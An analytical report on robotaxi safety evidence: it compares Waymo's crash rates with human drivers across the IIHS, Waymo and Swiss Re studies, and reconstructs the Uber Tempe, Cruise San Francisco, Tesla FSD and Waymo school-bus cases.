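Waymo first ran its cars with safety drivers. In 2020 it opened a robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix, and its cars drove only 74,000 miles there that year without a human driver. It added San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) study that is the source of the 68 percent figure cited earlier. The table shows millions of miles driven without a human driver, with the totals from Waymo.

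| Area | Opening year | 2024 | Total to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.07 (2020) | 20.9 | 92.1 |
| San Francisco | 0.07 (2022) | 13.5 | 82.4 |
| Los Angeles | 0.14 (2023) | 5.0 | 67.1 |
| Austin | – | – | 21.1 |
| Atlanta | – | – | 8.6 |

Waymo's paid rides rose from 10,000 a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, and had passed 500,000 by September 2026. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026) reports a fleet of more than 4,000 cars in 15 US cities. Growth in mileage is no longer speeding up, however. Waymo's updates in March, June and September 2026 covered totals of 170, 220 and 271 million miles, an increase of about 50 million miles a quarter.

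Waymo added freeways last, and its driverless cars did not use them between 2021 and 2024. According to CBS News' *Miami police cruiser and Waymo collide, sending 1 to the hospital*, California banned driverless Waymos from freeways in 2026, and the company then suspended freeway driving everywhere. Mondo's *Robotaksi završio na šinama, pa ubacio u rikverc i probio rampu* reports that the state called the cars an immediate danger to public safety because some had entered roadworks near San Francisco and tried to get around a police roadblock.

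### What the permits require

California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues testing and deployment permits, and its Public Utilities Commission decides separately whether a company may carry passengers and charge them. In August 2023 the commission allowed Waymo and its competitor Cruise to sell driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour. San Francisco's transportation authority noted in 2025 that companies could get the state's approval without showing a particular crash rate. The state can still withdraw permission afterwards, as it did with the freeway ban.

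The federal government regulates the vehicle more than the driving. Amazon's Zoox needed an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) before it could charge for rides in its purpose-built robotaxis, according to the Los Angeles Times' *L.A. now has more driverless cars, involved in more crashes* (2026). But Koopman (2023), in *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues*, pointed out that NHTSA had no safety test for automated driving and acted through recalls after problems appeared on the road.

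Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while automation is in use or within 30 seconds of its use. At first, any physical contact counted. In June 2025, the agency raised the threshold to be closer to the one for police reports.

Rising crash counts are therefore hard to interpret by themselves. The Los Angeles Times counts 69 Waymo crashes in Los Angeles County in 2024, 219 in 2025 and 186 so far in 2026. The cars drove about 5 million miles there in 2024, so they had nearly 14 crashes per million miles. Over the next 18 months they drove about 62 million miles and had 405 crashes, or fewer than 7 per million. Some of that fall must be due to the new threshold.

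### The IIHS count

Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute funded by car insurers, tried to make the crash records of human drivers and robotaxis comparable. Human crashes appear in police databases only if somebody reports them, whereas Waymo's reports up to 2024 included scrapes that no ordinary driver would have mentioned. The team therefore read the companies' description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no company name.

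NHTSA's records contain 977 separate incidents involving self-driving cars from July 2021 to December 2024. Researchers removed those that were not crashes or that happened off public roads or while a person was driving. Of the remaining 736, they judged 80 reportable and 79 possibly reportable. Driverless Waymo cars accounted for 64 of these 159, over about 50 million miles. In the same urban areas, human drivers had about 900,000 police-reported crash involvements over 222 billion miles, excluding motorways.

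Waymo's rate was 1.28 per million miles and the human rate was 4.06, a ratio of 0.32 (95 percent confidence interval, 0.25 to 0.40). For crashes with non-fatal injuries, the ratio was 0.19 (interval, 0.11 to 0.32).

The first ratio depends heavily on the team's judgement. Only 25 of the 64 crashes were clearly reportable, and counting those alone would put Waymo 88 percent below the human rate. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo incidents in the sample, including scrapes, would put it 83 percent above the human rate, but that comparison would be unfair because people don't report more than half of their own crashes. Including the doubtful cases was a cautious choice, but another team could have reached a noticeably different figure.

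The advantage also varied by place and type of crash. Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles, 35 percent lower in San Francisco and 3 percent higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo cars rarely rear-ended another vehicle, but other drivers rear-ended them at 60 percent of the usual human rate, a difference that could be due to chance. One crash involved a pedestrian and three involved cyclists. The ratio of Waymo's rate to the human rate was 1.19 for crashes with cyclists, but its interval ran from 0.38 to 3.69, too wide to show which rate was higher.

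### Waymo's own count

Waymo's comparison covers more than five times the distance. Waymo's researchers developed the method in peer-reviewed papers, and the company updates the figures every quarter. The counts below are derived from the rates and differences it publishes. The ranges are calculated from Waymo's counts alone, because the human benchmark is based on billions of miles and adds little random error.

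| Crashes over 271 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 58 | 3 | 95 percent | 85 to 99 |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82 percent | 79 to 85 |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82 percent | 77 to 85 |
| Injury in a crash with a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93 percent | 84 to 97 |
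| Injury in a crash with a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86 percent | 74 to 94 |

These counts include crashes regardless of fault but leave out those in which nothing touched the Waymo, such as when a driver swerves around it and hits a third car. Police databases also leave out untouched vehicles, so the same rule applies to both counts, but neither includes harm that a car causes by blocking the road.

Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi fleet records its own miles and usually only one side of each collision, so comparing its rate with crashes per mile for all traffic would make the fleet look about twice as bad as it is.

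### Which human drivers to compare with

The injury reductions in the two studies are almost identical, at 81 and 82 percent, yet the human rates behind them are far apart.

| Area | IIHS, human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 1.42 | 3.25 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 6.71 |

Part of the difference comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human rate by a factor of about 1.5. This correction accounts for nearly all of the gap in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but a factor of 3.6 remains in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the wider urban region, whereas Waymo used county records and gave more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most, which have more crashes.

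San Francisco strongly affects the overall result because it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers. Replacing Waymo's benchmark for that city with the IIHS rate, corrected in the same way for unreported crashes, would lower the overall reduction in injury crashes from 82 to about 71 percent. Also dropping the correction everywhere would lower it to about 57 percent. Waymo's benchmark probably matches the streets its cars use more closely than the IIHS rate does, but the company chose it.

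Other differences are harder to adjust for. Nearly half of the Waymo crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8 percent of the human crashes. In *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), Henry Liu, who leads the University of Michigan's testing centre, says that comparing slow city streets with the way people usually drive is not "apples to apples". Darkness probably biases the comparison the other way, against Waymo. It was dark in 41 percent of the Waymo crashes and 27 percent of the human ones, which suggests that Waymo does more of its driving at night, when people crash more. Neither study could correct for this because nobody has human mileage by hour for these streets.

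Both studies also use Waymo's own mileage and crash descriptions. The IIHS researchers are independent of the company, which partly answers Liu's complaint that he had seen no unbiased analysis, but they could not check the reports against the cars' recordings. Reports of crashes they judged more serious mentioned the police more often, which is mild evidence that they sorted the crashes sensibly. Koopman had asked in 2023 for the right to audit what companies report.

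### Insurance claims

The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, used liability claims instead of police records. People make these claims when they believe the other party owes them money. Over the first 3.8 million driverless miles, property damage claims were 76 percent less frequent than for human drivers, and there were no bodily injury claims. A second study, which Waymo lists as still under peer review, covered 25 million miles and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims.

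The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, which answers part of Koopman's worry about a "risk subsidy" from modern equipment. Waymo had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than these cars. The newer cars therefore had only about 14 percent fewer property damage claims and 20 percent fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car, far too little to explain Waymo's advantage. But not all newer cars have automatic emergency braking, and their owners are not a random sample of drivers.

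Claims depend partly on fault, so they are a better measure of how well the car drives than a count of all crashes, which includes those where another driver runs into it. Claims also depend on what people do after a crash, and someone who hits a car covered in cameras may be less inclined to claim. Swiss Re is independent of Waymo, but the two companies did the study together.

### Empty seats, remote staff and changing software

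Robotaxis often drive empty, with no occupants to injure. Koopman, quoted by Zipper, expects about a third as much harm to occupants as in an ordinary taxi, because a robotaxi is empty half the time and carries one passenger the other half, averaging 0.5 occupants, while a taxi also has a driver and averages 1.5. In the IIHS sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 81 percent caused only property damage, compared with 55 percent when someone was aboard.

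Waymo replies that its airbags open whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes and injury crashes both fell by 82 percent. This is good evidence about how often serious impacts happen, but it doesn't show how many people would be hurt if the cars were full.

Waymo's record also reflects the work of its remote staff, whom a car can contact for help in uncertain situations. The engineer Missy Cummings argues that a company cannot claim its car is safe without describing this "human babysitting". The German auditor TÜV SÜD found that Waymo's remote assistance programme met industry standards, but Zipper reports that outsiders still do not know how many staff there are per car. If that number falls as the fleet grows, the system will differ somewhat from the one that drove the earlier miles.

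The software also changed. Waymo pools all versions because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes for each version. Koopman objects to carrying a record over to new software and wants companies to "reset the odometer" after a major update. Liu shares his objection. The IIHS figures show the crash rate falling from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but a yearly average would hide one bad release.

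How long it would take to rebuild the evidence after a reset depends on the outcome measured. At about 4 million miles a week, Waymo has roughly 12 injury crashes a month, so a version that doubled that rate would be noticeable within a month or two. Serious-injury crashes are too rare to reveal a change that quickly. Comparing the June and March totals suggests that the fleet had none in the 51 million miles it drove in the second quarter of 2026. Even if an update had tripled the previous rate, there would have been about a one-in-eight chance of seeing none that quarter.

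### What 271 million miles can say about deaths

Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths separately. A rough calculation supports that. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, they would have been involved in about six over Waymo's 271 million miles. Waymo cars had been involved in two by the end of June 2026, and did not appear to be at fault in either.

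Waymo's two fatal crashes are a third of the six expected at the human rate, but a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. The 95 percent interval for Waymo's rate runs from 4 percent to 121 percent of the human rate. A third fatal crash happened in Dallas in August. Including that crash and another 50 million miles for the summer gives three fatal crashes against about seven expected, which leaves the conclusion as uncertain as before.

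The simpler method of dividing miles by deaths can give very different results over time. Zipper quotes Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, who divided 127 million miles by two deaths and found Waymo worse than human drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. The same division now gives one death per 136 million miles, which is better than the human figure. Neither result means much. The method is also unfair to Waymo, because the national figure spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle, while Raifman's counts a death in a crash involving several vehicles entirely against the robotaxi.

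The rate of serious crashes is a doubtful guide to the rate of fatal ones. If both fatal crashes are among Waymo's three serious crashes, two of the three killed someone, compared with roughly one in ten serious crashes involving human drivers. Three crashes are too few to establish a pattern, but they are enough to show that a 95 percent reduction in serious crashes need not mean an equal reduction in fatal ones.

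If Waymo's true rate of fatal crashes is half the human rate, its fleet would need to drive about 1.2 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of demonstrating an improvement. At 50 million miles a quarter, reaching that total would take another four and a half years. Koopman estimates that the fleet would need about 2 billion miles.

### Why one company's record does not cover another

Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco until October 2023. Teoh and colleagues could not calculate its crash rate because the company published too little about its mileage, but they judged 32 of its driverless crashes in the city to be possibly reportable. Koopman's slides from that month put Cruise and Waymo at about 5 million miles each in San Francisco. If Cruise drove all of its miles without a safety driver, it had about 6.4 possibly reportable crashes per million miles, more than twice the rate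 of human drivers in the same area and about four times Waymo's. The mileage is a round number, so these multiples could easily be off by half. Even so, Waymo's results should not be treated as evidence about driverless cars in general.

### Customers as supervisors

Tesla sells a Level 2 system, which the owner has to supervise, and collects data from the customers who use it, whereas Waymo pays its safety drivers and began with a few mapped districts. Tesla's customers use the system wherever they drive, so the company gets data on far more kinds of road, weather and unusual object, at little cost. This gives it an advantage in finding situations missing from a training set.

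Crash records from supervised driving are much weaker evidence about how a system would drive without a supervisor. Suppose customers drive a billion miles and crash 300 times. By RAND's benchmark, human drivers would have about 1,900 reported crashes over that distance, so the supervised system looks six times safer. But the system might also have made 100,000 mistakes that would have caused a crash, of which the customers corrected all but 300. Without them, it would crash more than 50 times as often as people do. A system that made only 400 such mistakes could have the same 300 crashes if its customers were less attentive and corrected only 100.

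Tesla would therefore have to know which interventions prevented a crash, and that requires judgement or a simulation of what the car would have done next. Owners also choose when to switch the system on. If they use it mostly on easy roads, its crash rate will look good for that reason alone. The cars' other safety equipment can make the system look better too, as in Koopman and Widen's "risk subsidy".

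Tesla started carrying robotaxi passengers in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. In October 2026 it moved the end of service there from 10 to 11 p.m. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company was working on avoiding pets that are hard to see in the dark, according to the Los Angeles Times. This gives a reason for restricting the operational design domain, but leaves open whether the cars also have trouble seeing people in dark clothing. An IIHS spokesman told Zipper in January 2026 that there was not enough data on Tesla's or Zoox's services to draw any conclusions.

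Less is known in the West about Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu. It operates in Wuhan and other Chinese cities, as Liu and colleagues note, but the American crash reports and the IIHS and Swiss Re studies do not cover it. A comparison would need Baidu's mileage and a human benchmark from the same streets, since an American benchmark would not apply there.

### Studies that would settle the comparisons

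A ride-hailing company that used both robotaxis and human drivers could assign each request to one or the other at random. The two groups would serve the same streets in the same hours and weather, which would remove the main dispute about benchmarks. Every car would carry the same recorder, so a scrape would be counted the same way for both groups. An outside body would hold the data, and the mileage would include empty miles between passengers. Waymo says that no public data exist on crashes and mileage for human ride-hailing drivers, so the trial would also supply that baseline.

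A trial comparing robotaxis with human drivers would not have to be large. At Waymo's present rates, 10 million miles in each group would produce about 3 crashes in which an airbag deployed for the robotaxis and 16 for the human drivers, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Waymo's fleet drives 10 million miles in less than three weeks. The result would apply only to trips that people take by taxi, and a company that expected a poor result would have little reason to take part.

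Robotaxi companies, like carmakers with large fleets, could also compare software versions by assigning them at random. Tesla customers could volunteer to have the company's supervised driving system available only on randomly chosen days. This would measure the effect of the supervised system but not of an unsupervised one.

Deaths are too rare for any study design to yield a useful count quickly, but regulators could at least learn more from the miles driven. Teoh and colleagues recommend that every company report its mileage by month and place, separating supervised from driverless driving. They also recommend that NHTSA record injuries on the scale police use and keep one record per crash. Their own method requires three people to read every crash description, which they consider unsustainable as the fleets grow.

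## What accident investigations show

Crash rates can show that one fleet does less harm than another, but not why a particular crash happened. To find that out, investigators reconstruct individual crashes from the car's recordings. They choose cases in which someone was harmed or nearly harmed, so their findings cannot show how often a fault occurs. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) looks for probable causes and recommends changes but cannot enforce them. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, investigates possible defects and oversees recalls.

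### A test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system was driving itself around a test route in Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The road was dry and lit, and an Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The table, based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified the woman and where it expected her to go.

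| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
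| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors worked, but the software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without predicting that she would cross. Each time her classification changed, the software treated her as a new object and discarded her earlier positions. It could not calculate her speed from a single position, so it treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted the usual path for that type of object, which for vehicles and bicycles was along their lane. It had no expected destination for pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

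The software recognised that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second whenever a situation called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, so that false alarms would not cause violent stops. The supervisor received no alert during that second. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision after the delay, the software did not use it to soften the impact. It sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually 0.2 seconds before it hit the woman at 39 mph.

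A rough calculation suggests that the one-second delay was not the worst of these choices, because most of the chance to save her had already gone while the labels were changing. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to an extra 5 metres per second squared each second. Under that limit, a car that started braking 1.2 seconds before impact would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later quadrupled the limit, which would have reduced the speed to about 23 mph.

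Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. The factory braking system avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reproduced the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard car of the same model avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

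### Why fewer failures can make supervision harder

With the Volvo's automatic braking off, the main safeguard was the employee in the driver's seat. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and avoid the collision. It named her inattention as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors.

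Koopman argues that supervision tends to fail at this stage of development because people stay alert if they have to intervene every few minutes, but their attention drifts when mistakes become rare. The danger of a supervised test depends on both how often the software makes a dangerous mistake and how often the supervisor misses one. The figures below are invented to show the effect.

| Miles between dangerous mistakes | Share of mistakes the supervisor misses | Miles between crashes |
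|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 2 | 2 million |

From the first row to the second, the software becomes 100 times better, but the test becomes ten times more dangerous. By RAND's benchmark, human drivers have a reported crash about every 525,000 miles, so the second car crashes about five times as often. In the third row, the software is good enough that a distracted supervisor matters much less.

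Koopman's own curves are also hypothetical, and the dip appears only if attention falls faster than the software improves. But the Tempe report cites research showing that people detect automation failures less well when the failures are rare. The supervisor had completed that route 73 times in autonomous mode. Koopman concludes that supervisors need closer checking as software goes from immature to moderately reliable. But about five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars.

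Uber already had a sign that its rules were not working. Cameras in its cars faced the operator, and although managers seldom reviewed the video, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018.

### What Uber could have found earlier

Uber's driving logs would have been more useful than its crash counts, which would not have revealed the problem. In 33 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in the 18 months before the Tempe crash, another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber had trained them for it. Engineers could have searched the logs for those encounters and measured how often the software changed its label for the person and how late it predicted the crossing.

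Finding the rules that discarded earlier positions and delayed braking might not have required the logs. Those rules were written by people rather than learned in training, so a hazard analysis that included someone crossing mid-block would have led a reviewer to them by ordinary tracing.

Uber's staged deployment only partly limited the harm. The company confined its cars to mapped routes, at no more than 45 mph, and kept them off the road in heavy rain or snow, but it had removed two of the safeguards that protected people within those limits. It stopped all road testing the day after the crash.

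Uber then changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake even when it could only soften a collision. It also changed its radar frequency so that the Volvo's own automatic braking could stay on. In a simulation of the Tempe crash, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Passing this test was a minimum requirement, because engineers who know the details of a crash can almost always fix the software for that crash.

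Uber resumed testing more cautiously in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car carried two people and a camera that alerted them if the driver looked away. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but that result does not apply to driving at 45 mph.

The Tempe figures also show why a single case can't establish a death rate. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or about 560,000 miles, with one death, which is about 160 times the US rate per mile. But this calculation leaves out Uber's driving elsewhere, and a route selected because someone died there will have a high rate.

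### Tesla's customers as supervisors

Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system, relies on customers to supervise it, a job that Uber gave to a trained employee. According to Land Line's *Tesla 'self-driving' feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, NHTSA began investigating the feature in 2024, after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog and dust. The agency has since upgraded the case from a preliminary evaluation to an engineering analysis, which means it has enough information to suspect a real and significant problem but has not yet concluded that there is a defect.

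NHTSA's analysis of Tesla's FSD covers 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The cars drive by camera, and a separate function is meant to detect when the cameras cannot see properly and alert the driver. In these crashes, the function failed to detect common conditions that impair a camera, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. It uses the same cameras as the driving system, so the two are likely to fail together. The late alert is also a problem in light of Koopman's argument, because a driver who has learned to trust the system needs more warning.

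Tesla had one of the largest fleets collecting data, including in bad weather. Estimating detection separately for each kind of weather, as Herd and colleagues did for a public set of road images, could have exposed the weakness without a crash. But Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying all crashes that happened with the system on, and the agency believes the company may have under-reported them.

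After the pedestrian's death, Tesla updated the function that detects poor visibility. A later analysis found that the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes. Uber had tested its new software by replaying one crash. A company that tested Tesla's update the same way might have picked one of those three crashes and concluded that the repair worked.

Tesla's release had no stage that could have limited the harm. Customers across the country already had the cars, and any rule against using the system in fog would have had to rely on the driver or on the function that was failing.

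Early reports of a crash can also get the cause wrong. In June 2026 a Tesla ran into a house in Texas and killed a woman inside. Federal investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which suggests that the software was not to blame (Newsday, *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, 2026). NHTSA is also investigating the crash (Campbell, *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, 2026).

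### A Cruise car in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a San Francisco street against the signal stopped in the lane beside a Cruise robotaxi, which had no supervisor on board. A human driver in a Nissan hit her, throwing her in front of the robotaxi, and fled. Koopman (2024) pieced together the sequence in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* from two reports that Cruise commissioned, one from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent.

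| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The software predicts that the woman will cross the car's lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan meet, but the software does not consider a collision between them |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses track of her and afterwards tracks her only intermittently |
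| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph and runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, after dragging her about 20 feet |

While a pedestrian was walking across its lane, the car more than doubled its speed because a learned model predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. The car could have avoided her entirely if it had braked as soon as she entered the lane. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk.

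A safety feature caused the woman's injuries after the first stop. The collision detector wrongly registered an impact on the side of the car, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a minor side collision, which makes sense when one has occurred. The industry calls the resulting stopped position a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the definition does not require the risk to be minimal. The car set off a twentieth of a second after stopping, before remote staff could assess the scene. It stopped again because one wheel was slipping against the woman's legs, which put the car into a degraded mode. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout.

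Exponent found no hardware or software fault. As in Tempe, the software had lost information about a person it had already detected. A company could measure this without waiting for a crash by counting how often a car loses track of a pedestrian who is within a few metres and in clear view. This count would be a useful safety performance indicator because it would probably produce data every day.

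Cruise's driving record contained no such warning. The collision was the first in more than 5 million miles in which one of its cars had injured a pedestrian. If human drivers injure pedestrians at the rate Waymo estimates, a fleet no safer than they are would have had nearly a one-in-five chance of injuring no pedestrians over that distance. No realistic amount of road testing would have included a person trapped under a car. To anticipate the danger, engineers would have had to ask during the hazard analysis when pulling over could itself cause harm. Koopman thinks the car should at least have needed permission from the remote staff before moving again after such a collision.

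California's Department of Motor Vehicles had asked Cruise to run fewer cars after one of them collided with a fire truck and a passenger was injured. The collision came a week after the state allowed the company to expand its paid service. Running fewer cars reduced the chances of the fault appearing, but the fault remained in every car still on the road.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Regulators needed to know what Cruise's fleet had done to decide whether it could keep operating. In the report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state's Public Utilities Commission, Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew the car had dragged the woman it hit before the company met officials the next day. Cruise's staff planned to show a 45-second video without explaining it. In three of the meetings, a bad internet connection probably kept officials from seeing the video properly, and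 nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Journalists saw a version that ended before the Cruise car hit the woman.

The Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars. Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and later laid off 24 percent of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

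Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found no evidence that anyone had set out to mislead them. The firm, which was working for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors but no regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, observes that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about those at General Motors.

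By the time the two reports came out in January 2024, Cruise had issued a recall and halted operations (Carrier Management, 2024). Outsiders therefore had no driverless miles with the repaired software from which to judge the repair.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's failures to stay stopped for school buses make it easier to judge a repair, because the fleet kept driving. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out. In 2025, cameras on buses in Atlanta and Austin recorded Waymo cars stopping or slowing and then driving past. In one Austin case, a student was crossing as the car passed.

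The rule about stopped school buses was not obscure. In 2018, operators of Uber's test cars could log events worth studying on a tablet in the car, and a stopped school bus was one of the standard examples. A developer could have used a borrowed bus on a track to test whether a car obeyed the rule.

NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 into Waymo cars failing to stop for school buses. Waymo finished updating its cars on 17 November and recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles on 10 December. The filing could come after the repair because this was a software recall. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo said the update had "meaningfully improved" the cars' behaviour. In December, after the update, the company met the Austin school district to review the collection of data on different light patterns.

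The violations continued, and by late January Austin had counted 23. The district was again asking Waymo to stop driving during the hours when children ride the buses (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). No child had been hurt. A pause during those hours would have been an easy way to narrow the operational design domain until the repair was shown to work.

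One violation after the update had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent remote staff a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), an agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. The software had correctly referred an uncertain case to a person, who made the mistake, so an update to the car's perception alone would not have prevented the violation.

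On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the violations the agency had identified came after the repair, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo said it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. Violations may have gone uncited, since a police officer has to issue a citation, and schools were closed for part of that time.

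NHTSA's finding does not show that the update did nothing either. If the update halved the chance that a car would pass a stopped bus, but the cars then met four times as many buses because the fleet was larger and the period longer, two thirds of all violations would still come after the update. To measure the effect, NHTSA needs the number of bus encounters before and after the update. The public cannot see even the total number of violations, as Bot Mutiny's blog post about the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), points out.

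Waymo could have collected better evidence before updating every car. It says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If that means 3,000 with active signals, a week without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence that the cars illegally pass fewer than one such bus in 1,000. With only a tenth of the fleet updated, collecting the same evidence would take ten weeks. This works only if a source other than the car records what the bus was doing, because a car that fails to detect the signals won't record a violation. In Austin, cameras on the buses provided that check.

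### A child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California, after she ran out from between stopped cars. Her injuries were minor. Waymo says the car detected her at once and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Using its model, the company estimates that an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

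The comparison assumes that the human driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph, but a careful driver might already have slowed down because other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so if the car had been going 16 mph and had braked equally hard from the same place, it would have stopped at about the point where it hit her. NHTSA is examining how Waymo's cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off and pick-up times, including whether they keep to posted speed limits.
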